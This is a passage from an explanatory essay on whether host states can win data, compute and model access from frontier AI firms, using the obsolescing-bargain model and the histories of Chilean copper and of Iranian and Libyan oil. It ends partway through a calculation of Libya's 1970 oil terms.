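# Whether host states can bargain for data and model access from frontier AI firms

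## What host states and AI firms bargain over, and the obsolescing-bargain model

Frontier AI firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general AI models. Most are based in the United States, but they sell to users and collect data in many other countries, and they look abroad for land and electricity for their data centres. A firm's host states are the foreign states where it invests, sells or collects data. Its home state is the one where it is based and whose law binds it first. In 2025 and 2026 several host states sought something in return for what they give the firms, sometimes from the firms themselves and sometimes from the United States government.

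Governments bargained with foreign companies over mines, oil fields and telephone networks long before AI. The best-known theory of how such bargains develop is the obsolescing-bargain model, in which the first deal favours the investor and the host reopens it once the investor can no longer move the investment. The theory bears on when a state should press its demands. If it holds for AI, a state that accepts poor terms now can expect to improve them after the data centres are running; otherwise, the first deal may be the best it ever gets.

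### What states ask for and what they offer

States ask AI firms for compute, data, model access and safety conditions.

Compute means the chips, buildings and electricity that train and run AI models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and that the biggest American technology companies would spend some $670 billion on compute in 2026. A host that wants a large data centre at home may need a foreign operator to build it, which exposes the site to the law of the operator's home country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, treats this as a trade-off for each government to settle, in which the benefit of a working, high-capacity site may outweigh the legal exposure.

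Data access is permission to use data that someone else holds, and either the government or the firm may seek it. A government may want its citizens' data kept inside its borders, or to see data the firm has gathered. It may also own health, tax or language records that the firm would like to use.

Model access ranges from ordinary use of a model to inspecting it before release. A state that already buys AI services may still want a guarantee that it won't be cut off. Anton Leicht, an AI policy writer, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that a country could build data centres to ease the labs' shortage of capacity for running models, and in return ask for access to frontier models at least equal to what American commercial customers get. Chatham House, a British policy institute, gives similar advice to states that are strong in a specialised part of the supply chain.

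Safety conditions are rules about how the firm tests, secures or restricts its models. The host may give up little by asking for them, but unlike a building, they are hard to check from outside.

Host states offer power, land, capital, customers, data and legal permission to operate. OpenAI (2025) announced a programme called OpenAI for Countries, with a first goal of ten projects. Under it, OpenAI would help partner states build data centres at home, supply a version of ChatGPT adapted to local language and needs, and keep improving its security and safety controls. Partner states would put money into a joint start-up fund and into the worldwide expansion of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture with Oracle and SoftBank, so a host's capital may pay for data centres in other countries. The promise to improve security and safety concerns OpenAI's own future conduct, and the announcement contains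 no term that would let a host enforce it. OpenAI made the whole offer "in coordination with the US government", so its home state is involved from the start.

How much of this a host gets depends on its leverage, the power to win better terms because the other side would lose more if the deal failed. Leverage depends on each side's outside option, the best it can do without a deal. A state with cheap electricity has little leverage over a firm that can find equally cheap electricity in a neighboring country.

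### Vernon's model, step by step

Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, set out the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Lorraine Eden, who later taught with him, reviewed his work in *The realist adjusts the sails* (2000). On her reading, Vernon thought conflict between companies and states was inevitable because a company pursues profit across the globe for its shareholders, while a state pursues many aims for its citizens within its own borders. The obsolescing bargain was his account of how that conflict unfolds in natural resources. Eden and Molot's *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains* (2002) restates the model with a developing country as the host and a foreign company that has come to extract its resources.

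Before entry, the investor has more bargaining power because it has capital and technical skill that the host lacks, and it can take them to several other countries. To attract it, the host offers generous terms, such as low taxes. The offer is often made in a concession, a contract that lets a firm exploit a resource or run a service for a set time under agreed conditions. Both sides expect to gain from the project, but the investor's greater power gets it the larger share.

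Once the investor has built a mine shaft or a pipeline, the money spent on it is a sunk cost, which the investor cannot recover by moving or reselling the asset. Before construction, the investor could easily threaten to go elsewhere, but now leaving would mean abandoning the plant. The later literature describes this as the host holding the investment hostage.

Time helps the host in two other ways. First, the host already has the capital and know-how it wanted, while profits keep leaving the country each year. This makes the original terms look worse, especially if the project turns out far more profitable than anyone expected. Second, skills spread to local workers and companies, so others could do the job and the host depends less on the foreign firm.

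At that point the host asks for more, from higher taxes to expropriation, the seizure of the firm's property. Vernon later phrased the host's question as "What have you done for me lately?" Rich and orderly states can also raise taxes. Britain raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil from 45 per cent in 1978 to 75 per cent in 1982.

That figure comes from Thomas and Worrall (1990), *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, which also collects counts of forced sales and seizures. Between 1960 and 1976, at least 1,535 foreign firms in 76 developing countries had to give up ownership, but they made up only 4.4 per cent of the foreign-owned stock in those countries by book value. Most foreign investment by value therefore stayed with its owners even in the decades that inspired the theory, and counting only seizures would miss bargains in which the host state changed the terms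 without taking ownership.

### The assumptions behind it

Vernon's sequence depends on assets that cannot be moved. If the firm can ship its equipment home, its threat to leave remains as strong as it was at the start.

It also needs technology that the host can learn or hire from someone else, since a government gains little by seizing a plant it cannot run. And the host must be able to sell the output without the firm. Copper has buyers all over the world, but only the firm would buy a component that fits nothing except its own products.

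Companies know this and try to protect themselves. According to Thomas and Worrall, a firm can spread the stages of production over different countries, choose technology that is hard to operate without its help, keep innovating, or hold back crucial parts of the investment. Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced its National Energy Program. When the company resumed the project, it divided the work into six stages so that it would still have something to withhold at each one.

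In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, Kobrin found strong evidence for the bargaining model in mining and oil, where its assumptions fit best, and much weaker evidence in manufacturing.

### When a deal enforces itself

No court can reliably compel a sovereign state to honour a contract with a foreign company. Thomas and Worrall therefore asked which deals would survive if each side kept its word only while doing so was in its interest, and called such deals self-enforcing. In their model, the firm invests at the start of each year, output follows, and the host then either takes its agreed share or confiscates everything. If it confiscates, the firm never invests there again, so the host weighs one large gain now against all the income it would lose later.

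In a simplified example with invented numbers, a project earns 100 a year and the host receives 30. The host could instead seize the full 100 in one year and run the project alone from the next, earning *w* a year after its own costs. Each year's delay reduces the value of money by a tenth, so 1 due next year is worth 0.9 today and 1 due in two years is worth 0.81. A steady yearly income that starts today is then worth ten times one year's payment.

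Keeping the deal is worth 10 × 30 = 300 to the host. Seizure is worth 100 at once plus 9*w*, since the host's own earnings begin a year later. If *s* is the host's yearly share, honouring the deal pays while 10*s* is at least 100 + 9*w*. Dividing by ten gives the condition

*s* ≥ 0.1 × 100 + 0.9*w*.

The first term is the one-off prize spread over all future years. The second is what the host could earn on its own, discounted because it has to wait a year.

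| What the host could earn alone each year (*w*) | Value of seizing the project | Smallest share that keeps the host in the deal | What happens at a share of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | Deal holds |
| 20 | 280 | 28 | Deal holds |
| 25 | 325 | 32.5 | Host wants more or seizes |
| 45 | 505 | 50.5 | Host wants more or seizes |

Only the host's skill changes between the second and third rows. Its engineers have learned enough to make 25 a year instead of 20, so a share that was safe no longer is. The outside option need not be domestic, since a rival company's offer to run the project and pay the host 25 a year would have the same effect.

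The firm stays as long as it earns more than it would by leaving. Suppose it spends 40 a year running the project and could make a profit of 10 a year by moving that money and its staff elsewhere. If the host takes 30, the firm keeps 70, spends 40 and makes a profit of 30, so it stays. It would stay at any host share below 50. When *w* reaches 25, any host share between 32.5 and 50 is better for both sides than a break, so they have good reason to renegotiate. These figures don't determine where in that range they will settle. In the last row of the table, no share is better for both sides than a break, because the host needs 50.5 and the firm leaves above 50.

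Suppose the project costs 150 to build. Before construction, the firm weighs that cost against its expected profits and will go ahead only if the host's share is at most 35 a year. Afterwards the 150 is a sunk cost, and the firm will tolerate a share of up to 50. The difference of 15 a year is the leverage the host gains once the project is built. A firm that expected to end up at 50 would lose money on the project, so it would have reason not to build at all. Economists call this a hold-up problem. *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* (an MNC is a multinational corporation) derives the obsolescing bargain from it, and adds that the firm acquires a motive to influence the host's politics by any means it has. Investment treaties, which limit the host's right to change terms, are one remedy.

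One result of Thomas and Worrall's full model makes any real case harder to interpret. They ask what contract a firm with all the bargaining power would choose. When the host cares only about the total value of its income, not its timing, the best contract for the firm starts with too little investment and pays the host nothing in the early years. Investment then rises, and payments to the host begin at about the time investment peaks. The promised payments deter seizure because the host would forfeit them, and the deterrent grows as they draw near. The host's prospects improve in steps and never worsen.

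So the host's terms can improve over time without the shift in power that Vernon described. In the basic version of this model, the plant wears out every year and the host never learns to run it. A host whose income rises after ten years may have forced the firm to pay more, or it may be receiving what the firm planned to pay from the start. The date when the two sides agreed to the increase usually shows which of these happened.

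The model assumes that a firm can credibly threaten never to return after a seizure. In practice the firm may well return, because both sides would gain by starting again. Thomas and Worrall rework the model on the assumption that both sides know this, and the deal becomes harder to sustain. In one of their examples, full investment is possible if money next year is worth at least 0.5 as much as money today. If the parties can renegotiate after a breach, that threshold rises to about 0.71, so the host must be more patient.

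### The home state

Thomas and Worrall left the firm's home government out of their model because they judged that investors could seldom count on it. They cited as evidence the Hickenlooper Amendment, an American law that obliged the President to suspend aid to countries that expropriated American property and failed to meet their obligations within six months. The United States applied it once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had nationalised the petrol distribution facilities of three American companies. Sri Lanka had nothing more to lose once the aid was gone, and it nationalised almost all the rest.

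Other home-state pressure worked better. In Eden and Molot's summary of the Canadian case, the oil multinationals defeated the National Energy Program by enlisting the United States government, moving drilling rigs out of the country and cancelling new investment. Vernon came to see the home state as central, and in 1981 described companies as "conduits through which other sovereigns exert their influence". Ramamurti (2001), in *The Obsolescing 'Bargaining Model'?*, split bargaining into two tiers. Home and host governments first settle general rules on foreign investment, directly or through international bodies, and those rules then shape what any one firm and host can agree.

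With AI, the home state has a more immediate tool than aid, the export control, which forbids or licenses the supply of goods, software or services to foreigners. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that in June 2026 an American directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls. Host states that had paid for access lost it through no decision of their own, even though Anthropic had no wish to reopen a deal.

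In the worked example, a home state can change either side of the host's calculation. If it refuses to sell replacement chips to a government that has seized a data centre, it lowers *w*, and if *w* falls from 25 back to 20, the old share of 30 holds again. If it stops the firm from delivering what the host was promised, it lowers *s*, and the host has less reason to keep its side of the deal. Home states also worry about the data centres themselves. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes frontier clusters in the Gulf as strategic American assets in a volatile region, which gives Washington a motive to attach conditions that neither the firm nor the host asked for.

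### Bargaining without an end point

Most of the bargains that scholars studied after Vernon did not obsolesce, so some concluded that the model was finished. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2005) instead revised it in *From the obsolescing bargain to the political bargaining model*. They kept the ideas that outcomes depend on each side's goals, resources and constraints, and that a resource is worth what the other party would give for it. They dropped the focus on the moment of entry and the assumption that power then gradually shifts to the host. In their political bargaining model, firms and governments negotiate repeatedly over taxes, standards and other policies, usually for a whole industry, and rival firms, campaign groups, other governments and international bodies also take part.

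Older studies measured bargaining success by the percentage of ownership the firm kept. Eden and colleagues instead ask whose goals the outcome comes closest to meeting, and allow that both sides may win. This works better for AI, because a government that took 51 per cent of a data centre would score well on the old measure even if it wanted a model for its hospitals and never got one.

Mexico's car industry, which Douglas Bennett and Kenneth Sharpe studied in 1979, is the case that most directly contradicts Vernon's model. Mexico's bargaining position was strongest at the beginning, because foreign car makers wanted access to its customers. Once the companies were established, local suppliers and dealers depended on them, the government still hoped for new technology, and the companies' power grew. A host that offers mainly a market may therefore need to secure its terms before it lets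 foreign firms in.

Eden and colleagues treat the obsolescing bargain as a useful but rare special case of their own model. That seems right as a description, but their wider model is weaker at prediction, because almost any outcome fits some mixture of goals, resources and constraints. Vernon's model predicts which way bargaining power will shift, so evidence can count against it.

### Predictions

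If Vernon was right about the mechanism, we should see the following in the histories of copper, oil, diamonds and telephone licences, and in any AI deal that meets the same conditions.

- The host's terms improve after the firm has sunk its money, with no comparable gain before. Mexico's experience, with the host strongest at entry, would count against the model.
- Demands rise with the host's ability to run the project or to find another operator. A host that cannot do either keeps to the deal even when the assets are stuck in its soil.
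- A seizure goes badly where the firm, or other firms allied with it, control the sale of the output.
- A firm that keeps supplying something new, which the host cannot get elsewhere, holds on to its terms.
- Where a home state controls something that neither party can replace, its decisions outweigh the bargain between firm and host.

Thomas and Worrall's work adds that deals which pay the host more in later years should outlast deals with a flat share.

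For AI, these predictions differ across the four demands. Buildings and power lines on the host's soil resemble a mine, so a state might reasonably expect better terms for them over time. Model access is a service that the firm can renew or withdraw from abroad, often with a newer model at each renewal, so the state's bargaining position may be weaker after a few years of dependence than on the day it signed.

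## Copper in Chile, from favourable terms to nationalisation in 1971

Two American companies, Kennecott and Anaconda, owned the mines that produced most of Chile's copper. American investors had opened El Teniente, a large underground mine, in 1904 and Chuquicamata, an open pit, in 1912. Kennecott later acquired the first and Anaconda the second. By the 1950s both companies had been investing in Chile for decades. According to *Expropriation Without Compensation* (Edwards, 2025), the large mines paid over 80 per cent of the government's foreign-currency revenue in the late 1950s.

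### Taxes and output under American ownership

Chile's taxes took less than 30 per cent of gross mining profits in 1940 and more than 70 per cent by 1954. During the Second World War the United States, the companies' home state, fixed its domestic copper price at 12 cents a pound, and Chilean copper sold there for 11.5 cents until 1950, well below the London price. These low prices reduced the companies' profits and therefore Chile's tax revenue.

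Heavy taxes also discouraged the companies from expanding, so in 1955 Chile tied their tax rate to output. According to Edwards, the new law replaced a flat 65 per cent tax on profits with a schedule that began at 75 per cent and fell to 50 per cent for a company that doubled its output. The old mines were already on Chile's soil, but to get new ones it had to offer the companies something in return.

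Anaconda took up the favourable terms and opened a new mine, El Salvador, but Kennecott did little. Kennecott invested $53 million in Chile between 1945 and 1965, against Anaconda's $347 million, according to *How Kennecott Succeeded in a Long-term Plan to Cut its Losses in Chile* (2011), an unsigned blog history. Chile's copper output rose from roughly 360,000 tonnes in 1950 to 540,000 in 1960, but Kennecott's production in 1962 was only a tenth above the base figure in the law. Chile had by then raised the basic tax rate to 60 per cent, with a surcharge of up to 26.25 points for companies that failed to expand, and Kennecott ended up paying more than 80 per cent.

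Chileans were also learning the copper business. The 1955 law set up a Copper Department to oversee production and exports, and its officials came to understand the industry's costs, finances and contracts. The journalist Norman Gall noted that the American companies had built up an experienced Chilean staff at the mines. Robert Haldeman, who ran Kennecott's Chilean operations from the mid-1950s, later recalled thinking that nationalisation was only a question of time.

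The two leading candidates in Chile's 1964 presidential election, who together won 95 per cent of the vote, both promised more state ownership of the copper mines. Salvador Allende wanted the state to take over the mines completely and at once. Eduardo Frei, the winner, wanted the state to buy 51 per cent and to double national output to 1.2 million tonnes by 1970.

### The state buys half

Kennecott surprised Frei's negotiators by offering them a majority of El Teniente. The mine needed a large investment to keep up its output, and the company didn't want to risk its own money on it. In 1967 Chile bought 51 per cent for $80 million, and Kennecott lent the same sum to the new joint company for expansion. The Export-Import Bank, a United States government lender, supplied another $110 million. Kennecott kept managing the mine for at least ten years, had its book value raised from about $70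 million to $286 million, and got the tax rate cut to 44 per cent.

Both sides stood to gain from the sale and the planned expansion, and Kennecott could more than double its income while owning half as much of the mine. For every 100 the mine earned before tax, Kennecott had been keeping less than 20. Under the new terms 56 remained after tax, and Kennecott's 49 per cent of that was about 27. Kennecott's *Annual Report 1970* (1971) said the expansion would raise output from 180,000 to 280,000 tons a year. If profit rose in proportion, and leaving aside interest on the loans, Kennecott would receive about 43, and Chile's taxes and dividends would rise from about 80 to about 113.

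The political scientist Theodore Moran contrasted the two companies in *Transnational Strategies of Protection and Defense by Multinational Corporations* (1973). Kennecott arranged its investment so that a seizure would hurt many other parties. It insured its $80 million with the United States government. It had the Chilean state guarantee both loans under New York law, so that it could sue Chile abroad. It then sold long-term contracts for the new copper to European and Asian customers, and raised $45 million by selling banks and trading houses in Europe and Japan the right to collect on those contracts. Haldeman said the aim was that nobody could expropriate Kennecott without upsetting "customers, creditors, and governments on three continents".

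Anaconda had far more to lose, since Chile supplied 67 per cent of its earnings in the mid-1960s, against 13 per cent of Kennecott's. In 1967 it refused to sell any of Chuquicamata or El Salvador, sold only a quarter of a new mine called Exótica, and promised to raise its output by a third. The copper price rose by half between 1964 and 1969. Critics on the left said that Chile would have received the whole windfall if it had owned the mines, and Frei reopened the question of ownership with Anaconda.

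In 1969 the company agreed to sell 51 per cent of its two main mines. *The Nationalization of Chile's Large Copper Companies in Contemporary Interstate Relations* (Fleming 1973) gives the price as about $175 million, the book value, which Chile would pay over twelve years in notes at 6 per cent interest. Chile won these terms, and an option to buy the rest from 1973, without seizing anything. But output was still far from Frei's target, at 741,000 tons in 1968 according to Time's *Latin America*.

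### The 1971 amendment and the excess-profits bill

Allende won the 1970 election with 36 per cent of the vote. The Christian Democrat who came third also favoured immediate nationalisation, and even the conservative candidate accepted it if Chile paid fairly. Allende's lawyers chose a constitutional amendment over an ordinary law because an amendment would cancel the contracts of the 1960s. Congress passed it unanimously on 11 July 1971. Kennecott had scheduled its expansion works to finish that March, and Chile's first repayment of the company's loan was due in December. Chile therefore took the mine just as the new capacity was ready and before it had begun to repay the loan.

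The amendment promised compensation at book value, with deductions. Officials subtracted any increase in book value since 1964 and the cost of defective equipment, and the president could subtract "excessive profits" going back to 1955. Allende set the limit at 12 per cent of book value a year. For El Teniente the sum, in millions of dollars, was roughly

319 − 198 (revaluation) − 21 (mineral rights and defective equipment) − 410 (excess profits) = −310.

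On this reckoning Kennecott owed Chile $310 million. Anaconda owed $78 million on its two main mines and was due $10 million for Exótica.

Kennecott objected that the $410 million was more than its total income from the mine over those years, which it put at $253 million. Edwards finds other faults in the calculation. One published set of official figures put Kennecott's average return at 59 per cent a year, because the figures were still based on the old book value after the 1967 revaluation. With the new value, the average falls to 32 per cent, which is still very high.

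Edwards's other objection concerns risk. A company that fears expropriation needs a higher return to invest at all. If *r* is the return available in a safe country, *p* the yearly chance of expropriation and *β* the fraction of value the host would pay, the return it needs is

(1 + *r*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *β*)) − 1.

With a safe return of 11.6 per cent, a 10 per cent chance of expropriation and compensation at half of value, the formula gives a required return of about 17.5 per cent. (Edwards prints 22 per cent for this example, but that doesn't follow from his equation.) A limit of 12 per cent would therefore treat part of an ordinary reward for risk as excess. The risk premium doesn't explain a return of 32 per cent, so the Chilean complaint about Kennecott had some substance.

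### What each company received

Eden and colleagues, summarising Moran, write that Kennecott obtained nearly full compensation and that Anaconda was nationalised "without any compensation". The quoted phrase describes Chile's offer to Anaconda in 1971, but the new government that followed the military coup of September 1973 settled with both companies in 1974.

| | Kennecott | Anaconda |
|---|---|---|
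| Share of company earnings from Chile, mid-1960s | 13% | 67% |
| Result of Chile's 1971 formula | Owes $310m | Owes $78m on two mines, due $10m on a third |
| United States insurance payments by late 1973 | Over $60m | $12m |
| Company's claim, as Edwards reports it | $276m | $325m |
| Settlement with Chile, 1974 | $68m | $253m |

The insurance figures come from Time's *Nationalization*. The insurer was the Overseas Private Investment Corporation (OPIC), a United States government agency. Anaconda had some cover, but much less than Kennecott.

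Anaconda had no allies, but it recovered more of what it claimed than Kennecott did. Fortin explains in *The Copper Policy of the Chilean Junta* that Chile paid Anaconda the full depreciated book value of its assets and dropped the excess-profits deduction, which came close to satisfying the company. Kennecott got about half of what it had called its minimum in 1971, and took three months longer to agree.

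But the totals cover different things. Anaconda's remaining 49 per cent stake in its two main mines had a book value of about $168 million, so its $253 million probably included much of what Chile still owed for the 51 per cent. Kennecott's $68 million seems to have been for its shares alone. *Telegram 216697 From the Department of State to the Embassy in Chile*, sent a few weeks after the coup, discusses whether Kennecott might take $80 million for its 49 per cent.

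At the end of 1970 Kennecott had $140.7 million at stake in El Teniente, with $50.4 million in shares and $90.3 million in notes for its loan. The insurance and the settlement together came to at least $128 million, or about nine-tenths of that. "Nearly full compensation" is therefore a fair description if it refers to the money the company had at risk, but not if it refers to the value of the mine. Edwards estimates that El Teniente was worth between $482 million and $666 million after debts, which would make Kennecott's 49 per cent worth $236 million to $326 million. The $68 million was between a fifth and three-tenths of that.

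Kennecott recovered much of its money early because of the precautions it had taken, while Anaconda had to wait for a change of government. Both companies eventually recovered roughly the book value of their shares of the mines, but not the market value.

### What nationalisation cost Chile

Credit to Chile dried up. The World Bank required "reasonable progress" towards settling nationalisation disputes before it would lend, and according to the collection of articles *Chile*, it told the government that the excess-profits ruling put this in doubt. Its staff also worried about falling investment and shrinking reserves. It is hard to say how much of the loss of credit was due to copper, because Richard Nixon had decided in September 1970, ten months before the amendment, to stop Allende from taking office. A generous offer to the companies might have softened Washington's policy, as Edwards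 suggests, but it would hardly have reversed it.

CIA analysts also reported a serious loss of technicians and weaker labour discipline at the mines, and thought output would probably run as much as 20 per cent behind plan for at least a year or so. If that lasted, Chile's earnings over 1971–76 could be some $600 million lower than under the old agreements. Some of the people whose local skills had made nationalisation look feasible then left. Time reported that by late 1973 the mines badly needed foreign technology.

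Chile also nationalised at a bad time. The London price had fallen from 81.5 cents a pound in early 1970 to 47 cents by the end of the year, as new mines opened elsewhere. The companies hindered sales by going to court in New York, Paris, Rotterdam and Stockholm and obtaining orders to seize Chilean copper in European ports. The state company, Codelco, also took over the joint companies' liabilities of about $700 million, which gave Kennecott's foreign lenders a claim on Chile, as Kennecott had intended.

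The settlements of 1974 came to $363 million, including $41.8 million for Cerro, a smaller American firm that had nearly reached a deal with Allende. Edwards calculates that Allende's own principle, applied with sounder accounting and a 14 per cent limit, would have produced between $85 million and $182 million for the three big mines. The comparison is rough, since the settlements also covered old debts and taxes, but refusing to pay almost certainly didn't save Chile money. The new government needed American finance, and the State Department said in its telegram that it would help Chile get it only if there was a satisfactory settlement.

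Even so, the military government kept the mines, though it favoured foreign capital in almost everything else. Fortin points to the unanimous vote of 1971 and to the army's view of copper as a strategic asset. Codelco's profits averaged $381 million a year from 1976 to 1979, about 27 per cent of invested capital, so an average year's profit exceeded the entire compensation bill. Part of the profit came from lower real wages. The finance ministry held the company's investment to about $130 million a year, only enough to keep output level as the ore grew poorer. By 2007 Codelco was the world's largest copper producer, with 11 per cent of the total.

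To attract foreign money for new mines, however, the military government guaranteed a 49.5 per cent tax rate for ten years, or thirty years in two contracts. Anaconda itself returned and bought the rights to the Los Pelambres deposit for $20 million.

### How far the case supports the model

Vernon's central claim fits Chile's case well. Chile's terms improved after the companies had sunk their money, through new laws and forced renegotiations rather than the planned increases in Thomas and Worrall's model. Chile's demands also grew as Chileans learned to run the industry, from a larger share of profits to half the shares and finally all of them.

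But Chile gained power only over existing mines. In 1955, and again after 1973, it had to offer investors attractive terms for new ones. Anaconda's return after such a hostile expropriation also shows how weak a firm's threat never to invest again can be.

Kennecott's defence limited the company's loss and gave the United States government money of its own to protect, but it did not stop the seizure. In September 1971, Ambassador Edward Korry told Allende that American taxpayers would have to cover the insurance if Chile didn't pay. Yet Washington also pressed Anaconda's case, and Anaconda was paid. The home state's control of credit probably mattered more to the final settlements than Kennecott's customers and bankers did.

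It is also hard to separate the effect of Kennecott's alliances from that of its caution. The company lost little partly because it had invested little, and its large low-cost reserves in the United States allowed this. Because of this caution, Chile lost two decades of investment at El Teniente before nationalisation, and none of the compensation figures include that loss.

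## Oil in Iran in 1951 and Libya in 1970

Chile found buyers for its nationalised copper despite the companies' lawsuits. A state that seized its oil wells in the 1950s could not count on finding buyers, because seven companies, known as the majors, controlled most of the tankers, refineries and sales networks that oil passed through to reach customers. Five were American (Exxon, Mobil, Socal, Texaco and Gulf). The others were Shell and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, later renamed British Petroleum (BP).

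Iran seized the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company's wells in 1951 and lost almost all its oil exports. Libya demanded more money from the twenty-one oil companies operating there in 1970, and by mid-October all the major companies among them had agreed to pay. The two countries were about equally important producers. Iran pumped a tenth of the world's oil in 1950, and Libya pumped 9 per cent of the non-Communist world's in 1970. Since no company could move its wells out of either country, sunk costs alone do not explain why Libya succeeded and Iran failed.

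### Iran's nationalisation and the boycott

Time's *Iran's Oil* (1951) put Anglo-Iranian's output at 700,000 barrels a day and described its refinery at Abadan as the largest in the world. The British government had held a majority of the shares since 1914, but *Public Interest, Private Profits* (Petrini 2014) explains that it let the company operate as a private business. Iranians complained that the company kept too much of the profit and discriminated against its Iranian staff.

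In 1947 Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to renegotiate Anglo-Iranian's concession. Two years later the company offered new terms. *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East* (US Senate Subcommittee on Multinational Corporations, 1975) describes them as better than those of any other producer in the region. A parliamentary commission led by Mohammad Mossadegh recommended rejecting them. At the end of 1950 the American companies in Saudi Arabia agreed to split their profits equally with the king, which made Anglo-Iranian's offer look poor. The equal split cost those companies little, because the United States Treasury let them set the payments against their American tax. Anglo-Iranian refused to improve its offer. In March 1951 the parliament voted unanimously for nationalisation, and by May Mossadegh was prime minister.

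Up to this point, Iran had behaved as Vernon's model predicts. It then created a state company to produce and sell the oil, but the major oil companies refused to buy it, for several reasons.

- Anglo-Iranian placed notices in the world's major newspapers threatening to sue anyone who bought the oil. A British court in Aden ruled in the *Rose Mary* case that a cargo from the seized wells still belonged to the company.
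- The American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told colleagues in 1952 that only the majors had enough tankers to move Iranian oil in large volumes.
- The other majors had concessions of their own, and didn't want to show their hosts that a seizure could pay.
- They could get oil elsewhere. In 1947 Exxon had signed a twenty-year contract to buy crude from Anglo-Iranian, which could choose to supply it from Iran or Kuwait.

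Howard Page of Exxon later denied to senators that there had been a boycott, and asked, "Why should we buy it?" Each company did have its own reasons to refuse Iranian oil, so no conspiracy was needed, but the effect on Iran was the same as that of a boycott.

The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) gives Iran's output as 242 million barrels in 1950 and 10.6 million in 1952, a fall of 96 per cent. Prices that Petrini reports allow a rough estimate of the lost revenue. Gulf crude sold for about $1.90 a barrel in 1954 and cost about 18 cents to produce in 1960. If Iran had received half the difference, the missing barrels would have earned it about $200 million in 1952. Britain added to the damage by banning exports of sugar and steel to Iran and blocking Iran's hard-currency accounts in British banks.

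Consumers hardly noticed the loss of Iranian oil. Middle Eastern output kept growing by around 10 per cent a year from 1951 to 1953, even though the region had lost about a third of its production. The other producers must therefore have nearly doubled their output in two years. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait gained from Iran's loss, so neither had much reason to help Iran.

### The coup and the 1954 consortium

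The boycott kept the Iranian government in constant financial trouble, but after two years Mossadegh still had not settled. The United States had at first looked for a compromise. It warned Britain against using force, and President Truman approved a policy that recognised the right of states to control their natural resources. But American officials came to fear that economic collapse would strengthen Iran's communist party and bring the country under Soviet influence. In August 1953 the army overthrew Mossadegh with help from the CIA and British intelligence.

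The new government still had to sell its oil. Herbert Hoover Jr., President Eisenhower's representative, needed companies that could find customers for it and also hold back production in other countries to make room. Only the majors could do both. The American companies that owned the Saudi concession, for instance, got the king to agree to a pause in the growth of their output there.

Control over the sale of oil gave the majors leverage over their home state as well as over the host, and they knew how much Washington needed them. The Justice Department was suing the American majors for running a cartel, and they told Hoover that talks on Iran would suffer if the department pressed the case. In January 1954 the Attorney General advised that the proposed consortium would not in itself break antitrust law. Truman had ended a criminal investigation of the companies a year earlier, on national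 security grounds.

Under the 1954 agreement, BP received 40 per cent of the consortium, Shell 14 and a French company 6. The five American majors each took 8 per cent and then gave up 1 per cent to smaller American firms. Eleven of those firms had asked for a total of 36 per cent. Page said that they had inflated their requests because they knew they would have to share 5 per cent, and that they had no outlets abroad.

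Iran got an equal split of profits, which Saudi Arabia had won in 1950 without losing any exports. BP lost its monopoly but kept the largest share. The boycott cut what Iran could earn alone (*w* in the first section's worked example) to almost nothing, so Iran would have done better to keep even a fairly poor deal. It is less clear that the boycott alone would have forced a settlement, because the companies returned only after the coup.

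### Why Libya had so many companies

Libya began exporting oil in the early 1960s, under King Idris. His government gave concessions to many firms, including a large number of independents (oil companies other than the majors). In *Libyan Ultimatum*, Sampson quotes Fuad Kabazi, a former petroleum minister, as saying that Libya wanted to find oil quickly and preferred independents because they had few interests elsewhere in the Eastern Hemisphere. A major might leave a Libyan field undeveloped to keep Iran or Saudi Arabia happy, while an independent would pump as fast as it could.

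The policy worked. Production grew by an average of 29 per cent a year from 1965 to 1968, according to the CIA's *The Economic Outlook for Libya*. By 1970 independents were producing half of Libya's oil according to Sampson, or nearly 70 per cent according to Petrini. Kabazi wanted fast development rather than bargaining strength, but his policy left the next government facing several companies that could not afford a stoppage.

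Occidental, an American company run by Armand Hammer, was the most exposed because it had refineries in Europe and almost no crude from outside Libya to supply them. It won its concession in 1966 with a generous bid that included an agricultural project, and was briefly Libya's biggest producer.

Libyan oil was also cheap for its quality and location. It contained little sulphur, and it reached Europe without passing through the Suez Canal, which had been closed since the 1967 war. The companies paid Libya nothing extra for the short journey. Exxon argued that if it paid more while the canal was shut, it would never be able to cut the price once the canal reopened.

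### The production cuts and the September terms

Army officers led by Muammar Gaddafi deposed the king in September 1969. Their first prime minister, Suleiman Maghrabi, had worked briefly as a lawyer for Exxon and gone to jail for organising an oil workers' strike. In January 1970 the new government opened talks on the posted price, the reference price on which a state calculates a company's tax, whatever the oil sells for. In May CIA analysts reported that Libya wanted to add 79 cents to the existing $2.23 a barrel, and that the companies thought 44 cents of this was not negotiable. Exxon would offer no more than five cents.

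Libya talked to the companies separately, beginning with Exxon and Occidental. Exxon was producing 750,000 barrels a day there but had large interests elsewhere. In May and June the government ordered Occidental to cut its output from 680,000 barrels a day to 500,000. The official reason, conservation, had some basis, since many oilmen thought Occidental was pumping fast enough to damage the field.

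In July Hammer asked Ken Jamieson, the head of Exxon, for replacement crude at close to cost. Jamieson offered it at the normal price for outside buyers, which would have kept Occidental's refineries running but was more than Hammer thought he could afford. On 4 September Occidental accepted a rise of 30 cents in the posted price, another two cents a year for five years, and an increase in its tax rate from 50 to 58 per cent. The extra tax replaced the back payments that Libya had demanded for the years since 1965.

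A short calculation shows what this was worth. Leaving out royalties and production costs, which hardly change the proportions, Libya's tax per barrel went from

0.50 × $2.23 = $1.12 to 0.58 × $2.53 = $1.47.

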